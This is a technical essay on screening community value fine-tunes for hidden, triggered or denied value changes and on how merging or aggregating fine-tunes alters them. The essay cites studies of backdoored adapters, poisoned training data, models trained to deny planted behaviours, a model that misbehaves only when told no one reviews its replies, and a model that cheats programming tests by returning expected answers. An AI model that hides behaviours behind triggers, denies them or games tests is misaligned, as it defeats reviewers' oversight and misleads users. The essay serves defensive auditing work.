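Learning the answer format also changes an adapter's weights. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on survey questions with randomly chosen answers, so that it could learn the format but no opinions. They then trained separate adapters for attributes such as age and religion, with a penalty for using the same input directions as the format adapter. Without the penalty, the distance from human answers to the World Values Survey rose from 0.13 to 0.20 of the scale. This suggests that, without the penalty, adapters learn format and opinions partly in the same directions, so a weight comparison would mix the two.

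### What a cheap screen may decide

A reviewer can settle a few questions from weight statistics alone. If every entry of the delta is zero, the community has submitted the base model unchanged. If two submissions have the same product BA, including the constant factor, they are the same adapter even if the files look different, and the reviewer needs to test only one. The file also shows the rank and which matrices were trained, so the reviewer can check these against what the community reported.

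A reviewer can also use a screen to decide which fine-tunes to examine first. Suppose the reviewer trains 20 placebo adapters with the same settings as the congregation's, and the congregation's delta has a larger norm than any of the placebo deltas. Another placebo would have the largest norm one time in 21. The result justifies an early look, though the cause may be religious vocabulary. A clearly negative cosine with the duty reference would be a reason to begin with the questions about parents.

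A fine-tune with a small weight-delta norm should still undergo behavioural tests. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's political positions with as few as 50 examples, and a contributor who knew the cut-off for exemption could stay below it by training more gently. A reviewer also cannot convert a norm into scale steps on a survey, or use the cosine between two communities' deltas to judge whether their members agree.

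The statistics are fast enough for the reviewer to run on every submission. The adapters for Qwen3-8B in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* change 252 matrices. At the speed Han and colleagues measured, decomposing all of them would take about a fifth of a second, compared with 38 hours for a crosscoder on a much smaller model.

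## Finding value changes that a contributor has hidden

A community may submit a fine-tune whose values have changed in ways its description leaves out. Suppose a congregation describes its model as giving more weight to duties towards parents, but the model also favours one political party. This could take three forms:

- **Undisclosed but visible:** the model favours the party whenever politics comes up.
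- **Tied to a trigger:** it favours the party only when a message contains a particular cue, such as the name of a town. Security researchers call the cue a trigger and the behaviour behind it a backdoor.
- **Denied:** when the reviewer asks about its political leanings, the model says it has none. A denial can accompany either of the other two forms.

Surveys and free-form prompts can find a visible change, provided some of them are about party politics. Triggers and denials need other methods.

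A community may submit a model without knowing that a contributor has changed the model's values. Anyone who can add to a congregation's shared dataset could poison it by adding examples that teach the model something the congregation didn't intend.

### Why average scores miss a trigger

Suppose the cue occurs in one question of a 290-question survey and shifts the answers to that question by three steps, the most a four-point scale allows. The survey average then moves by only 0.01 steps, well below the 0.06 steps of sampling noise in the earlier example. More probably, the cue occurs in none of the questions, so the average doesn't move at all, however many answers the reviewer collects.

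Good survey practice makes hidden value changes harder to find because it removes any hint about who is asking, and such a hint can be what triggers the changed values. The trigger could be the user's employer, the language of the question or a line in the system prompt.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how well a trigger can hide a behaviour. They built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They paired each model with a control that lacked the behaviour, then tried ten known ways of drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies each. The models with hidden behaviours and the controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

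A test of ordinary performance can also miss a hidden change. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that make a small Qwen model label messages as attacks or as harmless. A clean adapter and a backdoored one both labelled 95.7% of the ordinary test messages correctly. When the backdoor's trigger, a citation of a technical document, came before an attack, the clean adapter labelled 1.7% of attacks as harmless, while the backdoored adapter labelled all of them as harmless.

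The second adapter had learned this from 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones. A reviewer who reads about 65 of the 571 examples, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned. The reviewer might not recognise it, but an answer that praises a party after the mention of a town would look odd in a dataset about family duties. Lelle also found that a larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so the sample should be larger where possible. If the community keeps its data private, the reviewer has to rely on the model or its weights.

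### A detector that reads only the weights

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) describes a detector that works without running the model. It calculates five statistics on the weight delta of each of four attention matrices in one layer. These are the statistics from the previous section, excluding the cosine. A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags any adapter that scores above a threshold.

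The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). Each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested on 50 new ones of each kind. All three classified every test adapter correctly. This is impressive for a method that needs neither the trigger nor the training data, but it is limited evidence that the detectors would work as well on community fine-tunes.

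The attackers in this test did not adapt to the detector, and the paper lists robustness against attackers who know about it as an open problem. Every poisoned adapter used one of two triggers. The paper names the training tasks of the clean adapters but not those of the poisoned ones, so a difference in tasks might explain part of the separation.

The clean adapters are a bigger problem for a reviewer of values, because none of those in the test was a value fine-tune. The researchers had trained them on general instructions, school maths and questions about short passages. According to the paper, poisoned adapters stand out because a simple link between a cue and a response dominates the weight delta. An honest community may want such a link, as Second Life did with its rule about lawyers. An adapter trained on little else might well resemble a poisoned one, though nobody has tested this.

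### How many false alarms fit a perfect score

Even if value fine-tunes looked like the clean test adapters, 50 of them would be too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, p is about 5.8%. Suppose 1,000 communities each submit an adapter to a shared library, and ten of the adapters have a trigger. A false-alarm rate of 5.8% would flag about 57 of the 990 clean ones. Even if the detector caught all ten triggers, only about one in seven flagged adapters would have one.

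Pooling the three detectors' results gives 150 clean adapters with no false alarms, which lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 2.0%, or about 20 false alarms per 1,000 clean adapters. But pooling assumes that all three detectors have the same false-alarm rate. That may not hold, because the single statistic that best separated clean from poisoned adapters was kurtosis for Llama, concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma.

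By the same formula, a proper test would need 299 clean value fine-tunes and no false alarms to bring the bound down to 1%. The formula also applies to misses, so detecting 50 triggers out of 50 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%.

The detector is worth keeping despite its false alarms. If a flag leads only to closer testing, 57 extra examinations may be acceptable, but rejecting flagged models could exclude 57 honest communities because of a statistic that nobody can explain to them.

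### A second study finds a different signature

Lelle's study, published in May 2026, also tests a detector that uses only the adapter's weights. The detector calculates the norm of the weight delta for each of the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusts each norm for matrix size, and takes their standard deviation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

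The separation nearly disappeared in the version with 7 billion parameters, where the random seed affected the norms more than the poisoning did. Lelle divides the average shift caused by poisoning by the standard deviation among clean adapters, and this ratio fell from about 4.2 in the small model to 0.26 in the larger one. The best of the study's 19 weight statistics detected only nine of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

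The table gives each statistic's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The February figures are ranges across the three model families.

| Statistic | February study | May study, Qwen 1.5B | May study, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Spread of norms across matrices | not tested | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | not given |

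The norm was the weakest statistic in February and among the strongest in May, while concentration did well in February and poorly in May. Lelle's conclusion that the May data are decisive evidence against the idea of a backdoor as a few dominant directions in the weights is too strong, because entropy, which falls when a few directions dominate, did about equally well in both studies. Still, the two studies used different tasks, triggers and layers, and a reviewer can't tell which signature a hidden political preference would leave, if it left either.

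On a small Llama model, four of Lelle's norm statistics again separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the groups perfectly by chance one time in ten, so a few perfect scores among 19 statistics are weak evidence.

### Testing phrases instead of weights

The more portable method in Lelle's study runs the model with each of 21 phrases placed in front of the same attack messages and records how often the adapter classifies the messages as harmless. It produces two scores, the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase's rate and that average. The gap is large if a single phrase has an unusual effect.

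When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, both scores separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. When none did, one score detected 25 of the 30 and the other detected 26. The adapters they missed had triggers that worked only some of the time. The thresholds from the small Qwen model also flagged all six poisoned adapters for the larger Qwen and all three for Llama, and did not flag the one clean adapter tested on each.

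Lelle set each of these thresholds at the highest score among only four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding all four, and at that rate 198 of the 990 clean submissions would be flagged. Two clean adapters also passed on other models, which is reassuring but doesn't change this much.

It's also hard to predict which other phrases a model will react to as if they were the trigger. After training on the same citation, the small Qwen model reacted to nearly any citation of the same kind of document but seldom to similar citations of other standards. The Llama model reacted mainly to the citation's first word, "per", whatever followed it. A reviewer therefore needs to test phrases that vary widely in wording as well as subject.

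To use this method on values, the reviewer has to compare the fine-tune with its base, because many phrases change a model's answers for innocent reasons, as stating the user's country did in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests. The reviewer could ask 20 questions about party politics, first plainly and then after each of 40 openings that mention places, faiths, jobs, organisations or dates. Suppose "I live in Egypt" moves the base model's answers by 0.4 steps and the fine-tune's by 0.5, while the name of one town moves the base model's by 0.1 and the fine-tune's by 1.6. The difference is 0.1 for Egypt and 1.5 for the town, so the reviewer would look more closely at the town.

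With 25 answers per question from each model, the 40 openings require 40,000 answers, and the plain questions require another 1,000. The largest of 40 differences will always look fairly large, even if it arose by chance, so the reviewer should repeat the test for that opening with fresh answers and new questions. Neither of the two adapter studies tried a test like this on values. The test can find only triggers that resemble one of the 40 openings.

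### Models that deny what they do

Asking a model about its hidden behaviour is easy, but a denial is weak evidence because fine-tuned models usually can't describe their own changes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of which methods uncover hidden behaviour in models trained to deny it.

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several concern values or politics, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, and withholding information from users who might harm animals. Some behaviours depend on a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

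Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to admit the behaviour. After this training, the models still showed their behaviours but rarely admitted them.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It converses with one of the 56 models, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

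| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply with a prescribed opening, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
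| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have a second model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and return all the replies. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat. Variety in the prompts therefore seems to matter more than access to the model's internals.

Tools that read or change activations, such as sparse autoencoders, helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, they succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confession, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat.

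The best tool worked far better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. All four groups are the same size, so its overall average of 58% implies an average of about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. Most communities will train on conversations or question-and-answer pairs, so 31% is probably a better guide than 58%. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

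Repeating the test on the same model may not help much, because if the investigator keeps missing a behaviour for the same reason, it will probably miss it in ten more runs too. The averages combine easy behaviours with hard ones. With chat alone, the investigator identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

The scoring also favours the investigator in two ways. First, it allows ten guesses, and a reviewer would have to check them all. Second, every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate. An investigator's score would not fall if it made ten plausible accusations against an honest congregation's model. However, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools.

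### From a signal to the right conclusion

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately by giving a classifier the true behaviour and using it to check whether a tool's output pointed to that behaviour. This is much easier than the investigator's task, because the classifier is given the answer in advance. The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap.

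The investigator often didn't use the tool properly, or at all. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Generating the prompts automatically solves this problem, which is probably why it raised success so much.

Other tools distracted the investigators. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an automated tester whose 106 standard scenarios are mostly about serious sabotage. Investigators who read these summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found deference to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs, but concern for animal welfare less often, in 37. Steering models towards honesty did more harm, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have, so a confession obtained this way is no better evidence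 than a denial.

Finally, the investigator sometimes had the right clue but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries of ordinary conversations correctly described a model's enthusiasm as growing during each one, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

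The same could easily happen with values. If the lens or a crosscoder returned "election" for the congregation's model, the reviewer would still have to think to ask about that party in that town. A tool's output is most useful when it leads to a batch of varied prompts, as with the model sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of that model, the investigator identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because latents about AI governance prompted questions about policy. But with two of the tools that generate varied prompts, the investigator identified it in 15 runs without using the model's internals.

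Having a model write the user's side of conversations can reveal a trigger that an investigator hasn't guessed. The investigator rarely found the model's flattery of Anthropic researchers through chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when the model wrote the user's turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

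A reviewer can get any open-weight fine-tune to write user messages by having it continue from the marker that opens the user's turn. The congregation's model should produce messages from worried sons and daughters. If it also keeps producing messages from people in one town asking about an election, the reviewer has a possible trigger to test. The reviewer should generate the same number of messages from the base model for comparison, because some recurring types of user will come from training that preceded the fine-tuning.

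### The comparison with the base model

None of the tools in the AuditBench experiments compares the model under investigation with its base, and the investigator couldn't put the same question to the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator may report one of the original model's own quirks instead of the planted behaviour. A reviewer of a community fine-tune normally has the base model and could discard such findings at once by putting the same question to it.

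After correcting a fault in some of their training data, Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to compare three of the models with the base and check for side effects. The methods revealed invented facts, digressions and an occasional inappropriate word. The researchers didn't score whether the methods also revealed the planted behaviours.

So no one has tested how much access to the base model would raise the 35.5% or the 58.0%. Minder and colleagues' lens helped an investigator considerably, but nobody had trained the models in that study to deny anything. A direct test would let the investigator give every prompt to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It would also include honest value fine-tunes among the targets, to measure false accusations.

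Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that its makers had trained to hide what it had learned. The model held 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models score highly, such as recipes with chocolate, and acted on them. The list of tokens that the fine-tuned model favoured more than its base did included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The researchers could link tokens on the list to at least a third of the beliefs.

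Some of those links may be due to chance, since the beliefs cover so many subjects that "math" and "JavaScript" both count as hits. Like the lens, the list gives only subjects, so "chocolate" could mean that the model adds chocolate to recipes or leaves it out.

The list depended on the text used, which is the more useful result for finding triggers. One belief was that Spanish answers score better if they mention a colour. Words for colours appeared in the list when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and signs of a belief about expressing probabilities as odds appeared when they used school maths problems. A reviewer should therefore run the comparison on several kinds of text, including every language the community uses. With the settings that Kocher and colleagues recommend, one run covers only 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each, so it is practical to test ten collections.

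Kane and colleagues tested a method on AuditBench's own models, though on smaller versions built from Qwen3-14B. Their idea is that a model which already has a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly. They fine-tune both the suspect model and its base on about 200 blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction p of the adapter's numbers. A judge scores how strongly each model then shows the behaviour, and the result is

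R = score after training the fraction p / score after training everything

If R is much higher for the suspect model than for the base model, the suspect probably had the behaviour already. The test is useful only at intermediate fractions of the adapter, because neither model learns the behaviour when the fraction is too small and both learn it from the whole adapter.

At fractions of 10% to 20%, the method distinguished all seven models tested from the base. It didn't need the trigger, and the examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly and dismissed safety checks. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Another Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. At p = 5%, the model reached an R of 0.64 for that behaviour, compared with 0.00 for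 angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

The test used the seven models that had shown their behaviour most clearly beforehand, which left out the one loyal to Russia's interests. The reviewer also has to name a suspect behaviour first, whereas AuditBench's investigator has to discover it. Kane and colleagues point out that they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

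The method works even with examples that are only related to the hidden value, but for community fine-tunes this is also a weakness. Examples that steer users towards vegan diets exposed the model with a hidden concern for animals, and they would presumably also flag the model of a community that had declared this concern openly. The reviewer should therefore train a placebo fine-tune on the same examples, along with an honest fine-tune that has the community's declared values, if one is available. If the congregation's model learns to praise the party faster than both, its declared views on parents are unlikely to be the reason.

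The method also takes many training runs. Kane and colleagues used seven fractions and five random seeds for each of two models, or 70 short runs per suspected behaviour. A reviewer who settled on 10% would need only 20 runs, including those at 100%, because calculating R also requires the run that trains everything. This makes sense when Diff Mining or a model's invented users have already raised a suspicion, but not for every submission and every political party.

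If all these tests find nothing, the reviewer can report which openings, languages and suspected behaviours the tests covered, but cannot rule out a trigger. Whoever combines the fine-tunes should assume that a few hidden changes have got through, and limit how much any one contributor can alter the result.

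## What combining the fine-tunes does to the measured changes

How much one contributor can change a shared model depends on what the communities provide and how someone combines it. Each of the three main methods requires people to know and decide different things beforehand.

| Route | What each community supplies | What someone has to know or decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | A weight delta | Whether all deltas start from the same base model, and how much weight each gets |
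| Aggregating preferences or rewards | A score for each answer the shared model gives | Who counts as a group, how to put the scores on one scale, and which rule combines them |
| Combining outputs | A whole model | Which model should answer which question, or what share of the population each represents |

### When opposite values cancel

Merging adds a weighted average of the deltas to the base model:

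W = W_base + λ₁ΔW₁ + … + λ_nΔW_n, where the weights λ add up to 1

According to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), models that share a training history can be averaged with little loss of performance, but models from different bases need their neurons matched first. LoRA adapters have to be averaged as products BA, because averaging the B and A matrices separately can cancel out two adapters that make the same change.

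Suppose two communities disagree about duty to parents, and each delta has two numbers. The first is the change in how much the model values that duty, and the second is an unwanted side effect, such as more hostility to strikes. Community 1's delta is (1, 0.3) and community 2's is (−1, 0.3). Their average is (0, 0.3), so the intended changes cancel but the side effect stays the same size. Unequal weights don't reduce the side effect either, since weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average of (0.4, 0.3).

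A reviewer who compared 0.3 with 1 might have called the side effect minor in both fine-tunes, but it is the only change left in the equal merge.

Real models are only roughly linear in this sense. Halving every number in a delta may shrink its effect on the answers by much more or much less than half.

### What has survived merging

The best evidence on side effects comes from Zhou and Rodolà's *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026). They took LoRA adapters that showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical or risky financial advice, and merged the two kinds with each other and then with a benign adapter. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, where 100% is the weighted average of the two adapters' separate rates if both were misaligned, or the misaligned adapter's own rate if its partner was benign.

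| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen 14B, misaligned partner | Qwen 14B, benign partner | Llama 8B, misaligned partner | Llama 8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

The shared side effect remained almost intact, as in the example. The unshared side effect faded much faster than it would if effects combined linearly, in which case an equal merge would leave half of it. The narrow behaviour lasted longer. With a 40% share of the benign adapter, one Qwen model kept 37% of its bad medical answers but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Checking a merged model only for broad misalignment could therefore miss the harmful behaviour that the training taught directly.

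These experiments measured misalignment rather than a community's moral views, and they cover only LoRA. But the communities' fine-tunes could easily share a side effect, such as biases from a large model that generated all their training examples, and merging would preserve it.

*BYOL* (2026) gives a more reassuring example of an unshared change. Models fine-tuned for Chichewa and Māori did worse than the original Gemma on three tests of bias and toxicity, and merging brought their scores back close to Gemma's. But the tests were all in English, so they don't show how the merged models behave in Chichewa or Māori.

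In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged models trained for conflicting aims. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, and scored the results with reward models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| The two merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
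| Merged after filtering the training data | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The plain merge kept 72% of the gain in helpfulness and 31% of the gain in harmlessness. A weighted average of the two models' scores with the same helpfulness would have a far worse harmlessness score of −1.87. But when Xu and colleagues added a third model, trained for honesty, to the merge, harmlessness fell to −1.38, well below the base model's.

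The filter kept only training pairs for which the different values mostly favored the same answer. This clearly helped, but with communities, the filter would discard the pairs that set them apart. It also requires access to the training pairs, which may be private.

Other methods, such as TIES, try to resolve conflicts in the weights. TIES drops small entries, and where the remaining ones have opposite signs, it keeps only those whose sign has the larger total. If community 1's number in the example were 1.1 instead of 1, TIES would keep 1.1 and discard −1, so the shared model would reflect only community 1's position. A real-world value is spread over many weights, so the outcome would be less clear-cut. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges fine-tuned models with safer ones, found TIES inconsistent and in some cases more harmful than plain averaging.

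Merging fine-tuned models can also fail to match training one model on their combined data. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether activation oracles trained on one or both of two tasks could extract a secret word that another model was hiding. The oracle trained on both tasks succeeded 23.7% of the time. The single-task oracles succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of the two reached at most 12.6%. A model trained on all the communities' data together could similarly differ from any merge of their fine-tunes.

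### Pooling rewards instead of weights

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tested the second route on Pew's Global Attitudes questions, treating each country as one group. A small Gemma model ranked the answer options or predicted the share of respondents who chose each one. For each country, a predictor trained on that country's survey answers scored the output. A server combined the scores into one reward and trained the shared model with PPO, without access to the countries' data.

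The server used the average score, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive rule that favours groups the model has served badly. If h_g is group g's past score, its weight is

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − h_k)/0.1), summed over all groups k

If two groups score 0.5 and 0.6, the worse-served group gets a weight of 0.73. When scores are similar across groups, the rule switches to the plain average, which may explain why the two methods often tie.

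The next table shows the worst-served country's Borda score in the ranking task. This score gives credit for each option ranked in exactly the right place, with the most credit for the top option. Before the reward training, the worst-served country scored 0.41.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
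| Borda score | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Exact match of the whole ranking | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In these figures, plain averaging did better for the worst-served groups in two of three cases, which doesn't support Srewa and colleagues' conclusion that the adaptive rule protects those groups best. Their discussion gives the adaptive rule a worst-group score of 0.61 with the Borda reward, but their results table lists 0.61 as the average over countries and 0.45 as the minimum. The adaptive rule did help on another measure, rank correlation. When that was both the reward and the test, the worst-served country scored 0.47 with the adaptive rule and 0.40 with averaging.

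The fairness index is also easy to misread, because it measures only how similar the groups' scores are. In one setting, plain averaging had a perfect index of 1.00 because the model did equally badly for every group, getting the whole ranking right only about 29% of the time.

This route produces no weight delta for each community, so a reviewer can examine the communities' scores beforehand but can't look for changes inside a model until the shared one exists. Communities can also misreport their scores. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single contributor can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by reporting a strong preference about something that nobody, including that contributor, cares about. They also prove that a method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can, in the worst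 case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k contributors. Under certain assumptions, their compromise removes most of the incentive to lie by taking a median of the contributors' estimated preferences.

### Keeping the models apart

If one community always answers 1 on a four-point scale and another always answers 4, their changes may cancel when the fine-tunes are merged. The merged model then gives the base model's answer, perhaps 3, which neither community chose. Combining the fine-tunes' outputs instead can keep both answers.

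*Modular Pluralism* (2024) is an early version of this idea. Its creators fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each copy comments on a question, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- It summarises all of them in one answer.
- It picks the comment that best fits a requested viewpoint and bases its answer on that.
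- It answers the question once for each comment, and the system averages the answer distributions, weighted by each community's share of the population.

The last method needs population shares, which may not exist for a group like Second Life. The others depend on the larger model's judgement. On average, the summaries reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of the sentences contained something that was not in any of those comments. A measured change in a community's model may therefore not appear in the answer the user sees.

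A new community's model can be added without retraining the others. Adding a model trained on Asian culture reduced the distance from survey answers in two Asian countries by 5.2%, and adding one trained on African culture reduced it in two African countries by 6.7%. But every community model has to run for every question. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reduces this computation by merging the small models that steer a larger model's output, and reports that the merged model closely approximates combining their separate predictions. However, each community's contribution again becomes harder to trace once the models are merged.

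### Robust rules and sincere minorities

Researchers in federated learning, where many participants train one model without sharing their data, have developed rules that limit what a malicious participant can do. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) describes three common ones. The median rule takes the middle value of the updates to each weight. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and favours those closest to their nearest neighbours.

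These rules work well against crude attacks. In an example from *FedRAD* (2021), ten participants send values from 1 to 5 with an average of 3. If one of them changes a 5 to 1005, the average rises to 103 but the median stays at 3.

Suppose ten communities submit deltas, each written as (value change, side effect). Nine submit (0, 0.3), and one, a sincere minority, submits (1, 0.3). Plain averaging gives (0.1, 0.3). The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give (0, 0.3), so they remove the minority's value change, just as they would if the tenth contributor were malicious, and leave the shared side effect unchanged.

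Experiments show this loss of accuracy with some combining rules but not all. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a news classifier on unevenly distributed data. With no attackers present, accuracy was 81.5% with a version of averaging that favours participants the model serves badly, 81.6% with the trimmed mean and 72.7% with Krum. Overall accuracy can hide worse losses on individual classes. In *BOBA* (2022), models trained with the median or Krum failed completely on some classes.

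Sun and colleagues also show that an update's size can't show whether it is honest or malicious if the system deliberately enlarges the updates of badly served participants. Their method checks each update against a few trusted, correctly labelled examples, and it wrongly rejected at most 9.7% of the honest submissions it was meant to protect. This works for news topics, but no one can supply the correct answer to a question about duty to parents. *LEAN* (2026), another federated method, avoids the problem by assuming that all participants are honest.

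The rules can also miss real attacks. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers who make the model less fair while keeping their updates within the normal range, and distance-based rules don't measure fairness. A delta that makes the model subtly favour one party could pass in the same way.

A simpler limit is to cap the norm of each delta. With ten equally weighted communities, no community can then move the merged weights by more than a tenth of the cap. A minority keeps its influence, but the cap shrinks the whole delta, so a community that also trained its model on a new language may lose much of its value change.

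### Measuring the combined model

The change in a merge can be forecast as the weighted average of the signed changes measured on each fine-tune, but this forecast can be wrong in either direction. It would have greatly overestimated the misalignment that Zhou and Rodolà diluted with a benign adapter, and underestimated the harmlessness of Xu and colleagues' two-model merge. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only when the other components share the behaviour. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) likewise found that a merge's success depended on the models, the direction of the merge and the task.

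The forecast is still useful for finding side effects that many communities share. Suppose each of 20 fine-tunes has moved 0.05 steps against strikes, with a standard error of 0.05. None of the shifts is significant alone, but their average has a standard error of about 0.011 if the errors are independent. To keep the errors independent, the reviewer needs a fresh batch of base-model answers for each comparison, because a shared batch would add the same error to all 20 shifts.

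The reviewer should then ask the combined model and the base model the same questions, and report the results separately for each community's questions. To see what one contributor changed, the reviewer can rebuild the merge without that contributor's fine-tune and test it again, which takes no new training. But in the cancellation example, the side effect stays at 0.3 whichever community is left out, so only the comparison with the base model would reveal it.
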